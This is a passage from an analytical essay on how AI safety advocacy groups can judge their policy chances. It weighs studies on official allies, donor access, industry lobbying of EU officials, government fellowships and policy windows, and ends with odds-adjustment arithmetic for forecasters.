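The 78% doesn't show that allies cause success, because officials may simply join the side that is going to win. Suppose each issue has two sides, and the favourite wins 85% of the time whatever officials do. If most of the senior officials join the favourite on 90% of issues, the side with more of them will win

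0.9 × 0.85 + 0.1 × 0.15 = 78%

of the time, even though they have no effect at all.

Mahoney and Baumgartner argue that officials have little time and spend it where they expect to succeed. If so, at least part of the 78% reflects officials' skill at choosing issues that are likely to succeed. The researchers did not record when each participant joined an issue, but after hundreds of interviews they believe that groups usually mobilise first and then recruit officials. Even if groups started most campaigns, we can't tell from that whether the officials changed the outcome.

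The interviews do contain evidence of how officials can change it. In the fight over normal trade relations with China, a congressional leader on the losing side complained that the White House could offer members help with unrelated matters, such as a road project. An outside group can't offer that kind of help or introduce a bill, which is why ControlAI needed Alex Sobel even though it had written the text of his ban. An outside campaign therefore needs at least one official as an ally, but having many more may mostly be a sign that it is already doing well.

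#### What attracts officials

Mahoney and Baumgartner also estimated what makes officials take up a cause. A side whose combined lobbying resources were one standard deviation higher had about 46% more officials behind it. Sides with White House support had 77% more, and sides with support from a party's leaders in Congress had 85% to 96% more. The budget of any single organisation made no clear difference.

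Their conclusion that individual organisations' resources do not matter is too strong. Everyone on a side shares the same allies, so a rich organisation that recruited all of them would look no more successful than its poorest partner. The researchers acknowledge that this leaves little for individual resources to explain. Still, their results suggest that a small AI safety group can gain more by joining a large and varied coalition than by trying to impress officials on its own. The opponents of the federal moratorium on state AI laws formed such a coalition, which included attorneys general and children's safety organisations.

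### Money and meetings

Donors may get more meetings because they donate, or because they give to politicians who already agree with them and would have met them anyway. Kalla and Broockman (2016), in *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials*, used an experiment to distinguish between these explanations.

CREDO Action, a liberal organisation with about 3.5 million members, approached the offices of 191 House members, all from the same party, who had not yet cosponsored a bill to ban a chemical. In each district, it found about a dozen of its own members who had donated to political campaigns and were willing to attend a meeting. It told a randomly chosen group of offices about the donations and told the rest only that constituents wanted to meet. Since the constituents were donors in both groups, any difference in how the offices responded had to come from what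 they had been told.

Senior policymakers made themselves available three to four times as often when they knew that the visitors were donors. Without that information, 2.4% of offices offered a meeting with the member of Congress or the chief of staff, according to a press report that Election Law Blog quotes. That is fewer than five offices, so the exact size of the increase is uncertain. Kalla and Broockman note in a summary for the Scholars Strategy Network that the visitors were not famous or especially rich, and larger donors might get even better access.

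Kalla and Broockman point out that an office might have taken the mention of donations as a sign that CREDO cared a lot about the bill. The experiment also involved only one organisation, one bill and one party. Most importantly, it measured access, not policy outcomes. Donors can get better meetings and still lose, because their opponents often have donors too. An AI safety group that brings donors to Congress should expect more senior meetings, but it has little reason to nearly triple its estimate of a bill's chances.

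#### Industry's access in Brussels

European Commission officials don't need campaign money, yet 84 of the 97 meetings that senior officials held on AI in 2023 were with industry, including ten with Google. Civil society had 12. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* cites this count from Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate influence on the EU.

Corporate Europe Observatory's *Big Tech lobbying should not derail the AI Act* (2023) puts industry's share at 86% and says that companies used their access to weaken the planned rules for models like the one behind ChatGPT. The balance was somewhat better in the European Parliament, where companies accounted for 66% of members' meetings on AI in 2023, up from 56% in 2019–22, according to Social Europe's *Big Tech lobbying is derailing the AI Act*.

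The imbalance extends beyond AI. Euronews (2026) reported research on 16 Commission departments in which 90% of lobbying meetings involved corporate interests and 8% involved civil society. Access also varied widely between offices. The industry commissioner's office held 131 such meetings in a year, while Teresa Ribera's office held 20, although she shares responsibility for European competitiveness with him.

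These meeting counts do not show whether officials favour companies or companies just ask more often. A fair comparison would need the number of requests from each side and the share that officials accepted. If industry made seven times as many requests, even an impartial official would grant it seven times as many meetings. The cause matters in practice because advocates could fix a shortage of requests by hiring more people. Despite having more meetings, industry did not get everything it wanted, since the final AI Act still places duties on the developers of general-purpose models.

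### Government experience and fellowships

Advocacy groups often want to hire people who have been lobbied themselves. 80,000 Hours ranks experience as a staffer, in a legislature or the executive branch, as the most valuable preparation, followed by public relations or communications. Elected office is an even stronger credential, and existing relationships with decision-makers help. Groups also value signs of AI expertise, such as a past job at a leading AI company, but some advocates said applicants overestimate how much technical knowledge they need.

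Employers can be wrong about what makes someone effective, and the fee data only partly support these preferences. Bertrand and colleagues found that lobbyists who had worked in the White House charged 12–15% more than similar lobbyists. Having been a congressional aide added nothing to fees after they controlled for connections, party and other experience. The job could still be valuable, because connections may be the main thing an aide gains from it.

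People with technical backgrounds can also enter government through fellowships. In the United States, for example, TechCongress and the Horizon Fellowship place specialists in congressional offices, and Horizon also places them in federal agencies. Programmes like these can easily count how many former fellows stay in policy or work on a bill, but there seems to be no published study that separates the effect of a placement from the quality of the people chosen.

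Suppose 60% of former fellows work on AI policy three years later, compared with 45% of applicants who narrowly missed selection. The placement then adds about 15 percentage points, and the other 45 reflect ambition and ability the fellows already had. A programme could make this comparison with its own records, or choose at random among finalists it considers equally good.

Offices that host fellows also differ from those that don't. A senator who asks for an AI specialist is probably already interested in AI, so if a fellow helps write an AI bill in that senator's office, someone else might have done that work otherwise. To measure a fellow's influence on policy, a programme would also have to compare host offices with offices that asked for a fellow and didn't get one.

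The study of departing senators is indirect evidence that a placement can have value apart from talent. Lobbyists lost part of their value when the senator they were connected to left, even though they were as talented as before. The study also suggests that the choice of office matters, since a connection to a member with little power brought lobbyists no measurable revenue. According to 80,000 Hours, moving from government into advocacy is usually easier than the reverse, so someone who is unsure could reasonably try government first.

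### Timing

Even a well-connected advocate can wait years for officials to care. In 1984 the political scientist John Kingdon described "policy windows", short periods when a problem, a workable proposal and a favourable political mood come together. Advocates who already have a proposal can use the window, but it closes before others are ready.

Segerie thinks AI safety has such a window now. In *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, he writes that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 model "cracked open a brief window of attention". This is only his impression, and a count of officials' statements before and after the release would be stronger evidence. The British and American bills to ban superintelligence fit the idea if, as Perrigo suggests, growing fear of AI prompted them.

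Attention to AI may not extend to the risk an advocate cares about. Segerie's team searched 1,534 written submissions to a United Nations consultation on AI and found "cyber" in 518 of them, "superintelligence" in 15 and "takeover" in one. Organisations outside government wrote many of the submissions, and a search for a few words misses those that describe the same risk differently. But Segerie sees a similar pattern among governments. G7 ministers included cyberattacks and biological weapons in a recent declaration on AI but left out loss of control. An AI-assisted cyberattack might therefore help a cybersecurity bill but do little for a ban on superintelligence.

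#### Do events do the work?

Some people think that laws follow shocking events and that advocates merely take the credit. Others think such events help only the advocates who have prepared. The two views can lead to the same forecast. Suppose there is a 30% chance of a major AI incident in the next few years.

| | Events do the work | Events help the prepared |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a law without an incident | 1% | 1% |
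| Chance after an incident, with a prepared campaign | 20% | 20% |
| Chance after an incident, without one | 20% | 5% |
| Overall chance with a prepared campaign | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| Overall chance without one | 6.7% | 2.2% |

Both sides would give a prepared campaign a 6.7% chance of getting a law passed, and both could explain its success after an incident. They disagree only about how likely a law would be if nobody had prepared. One side thinks the campaign doesn't change the chance of a law, and the other thinks it triples it.

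California's SB-53 is evidence that preparation matters. 80,000 Hours describes how Scott Wiener's office and its allies introduced a placeholder bill in January 2025, about three months after the veto of SB-1047. This let them add the recommendations of the governor's panel to a bill already moving through the legislature. If they had waited for the panel's report, they would probably have missed that year's session. ControlAI had likewise spent more than a year recruiting British lawmakers, including Sobel, before he introduced the ban.

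Preparation does not guarantee success, even after a huge event. Advocates have long wanted mandatory screening of synthetic DNA orders, to make it harder to build a dangerous virus. The Covid-19 pandemic drew wide attention to the danger of viruses, and the US government's AI Action Plan mentioned screening. But as Segerie complains, screening is still not mandatory.

Publicity can also put officials off. In Mahoney and Baumgartner's data, every 100 extra news stories about an issue was associated with about 5% fewer official allies, controlling for the resources and senior support on each side. They suggest that heavy coverage can be a sign of controversy. Few of the issues they studied received nearly as much coverage as AI does now, so the 5% figure can't be reliably extended to thousands of stories.

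A major AI incident becomes news in every American state at once, so a better test would be whether states that already had a draft bill and an organised campaign passed more laws afterwards than states without them. Researchers would have to allow for advocates' tendency to start in friendly states, perhaps by comparing states with similar politics and records on technology law.

### How to adjust an estimate

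To use this evidence, a forecaster only needs to know whether a factor correlates with success. For example, senior allies raise a campaign's estimated chance of success even if they joined because it was likely to win. An advocate deciding how to spend the next year needs to know how much recruiting an ally would improve the campaign's chances, which is harder to learn.

By the earlier estimate, a coalition that wants a substantial federal AI law within four years and faces a neutral White House has a 10% chance of success. Its chance is higher if it turns out to have more senior officials on its side than its opponents have. If one of two sides wins each issue, 78% of winners and 22% of losers have that advantage, so it raises the odds of success by a factor of 78/22, or about 3.5. The coalition's odds go from 1:9 to 3.5:9, a 28% chance. This calculation is rough because the 78% combines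 campaigns for change with defences of existing policy.

The increase should be smaller if the officials joined as a favour or after years of pressure, because their support is then weaker evidence that the bill was already likely to pass. An advocate who persuades one more senator to lead on the issue should not claim to have added 18 points.

| Factor | What an individual can change | What to do with the estimate |
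|---|---|---|
| Connections | Can work in a legislator's office, ask for introductions or hire a former staffer | Raise it for contacts on the committee that handles the bill, and allow for their departure |
| Senior allies | Can recruit a sponsor, but can rarely move the White House or party leaders | Raise it substantially for officials who lead in public, and very little for signatures |
| Donors | Can invite supporters who donate | Expect more senior meetings, with little change in the chance of a law |
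| Government experience | Can apply for a job or fellowship | Add only the gain over similar people without the placement |
| Timing | Can have a bill and a sponsor ready, but cannot choose when attention comes | Average the chances with and without an event |

These adjustments overlap. A former staffer knows officials, some of whom grant meetings and later become allies, so a forecaster who adjusts separately for each counts one advantage several times. Suppose that experience, connections and allies each seem to double the odds of a bill that starts with a 10% chance of passing. Its chance would rise to 47% if the three effects were independent, but only to 18% if they all reflected the same advantage.
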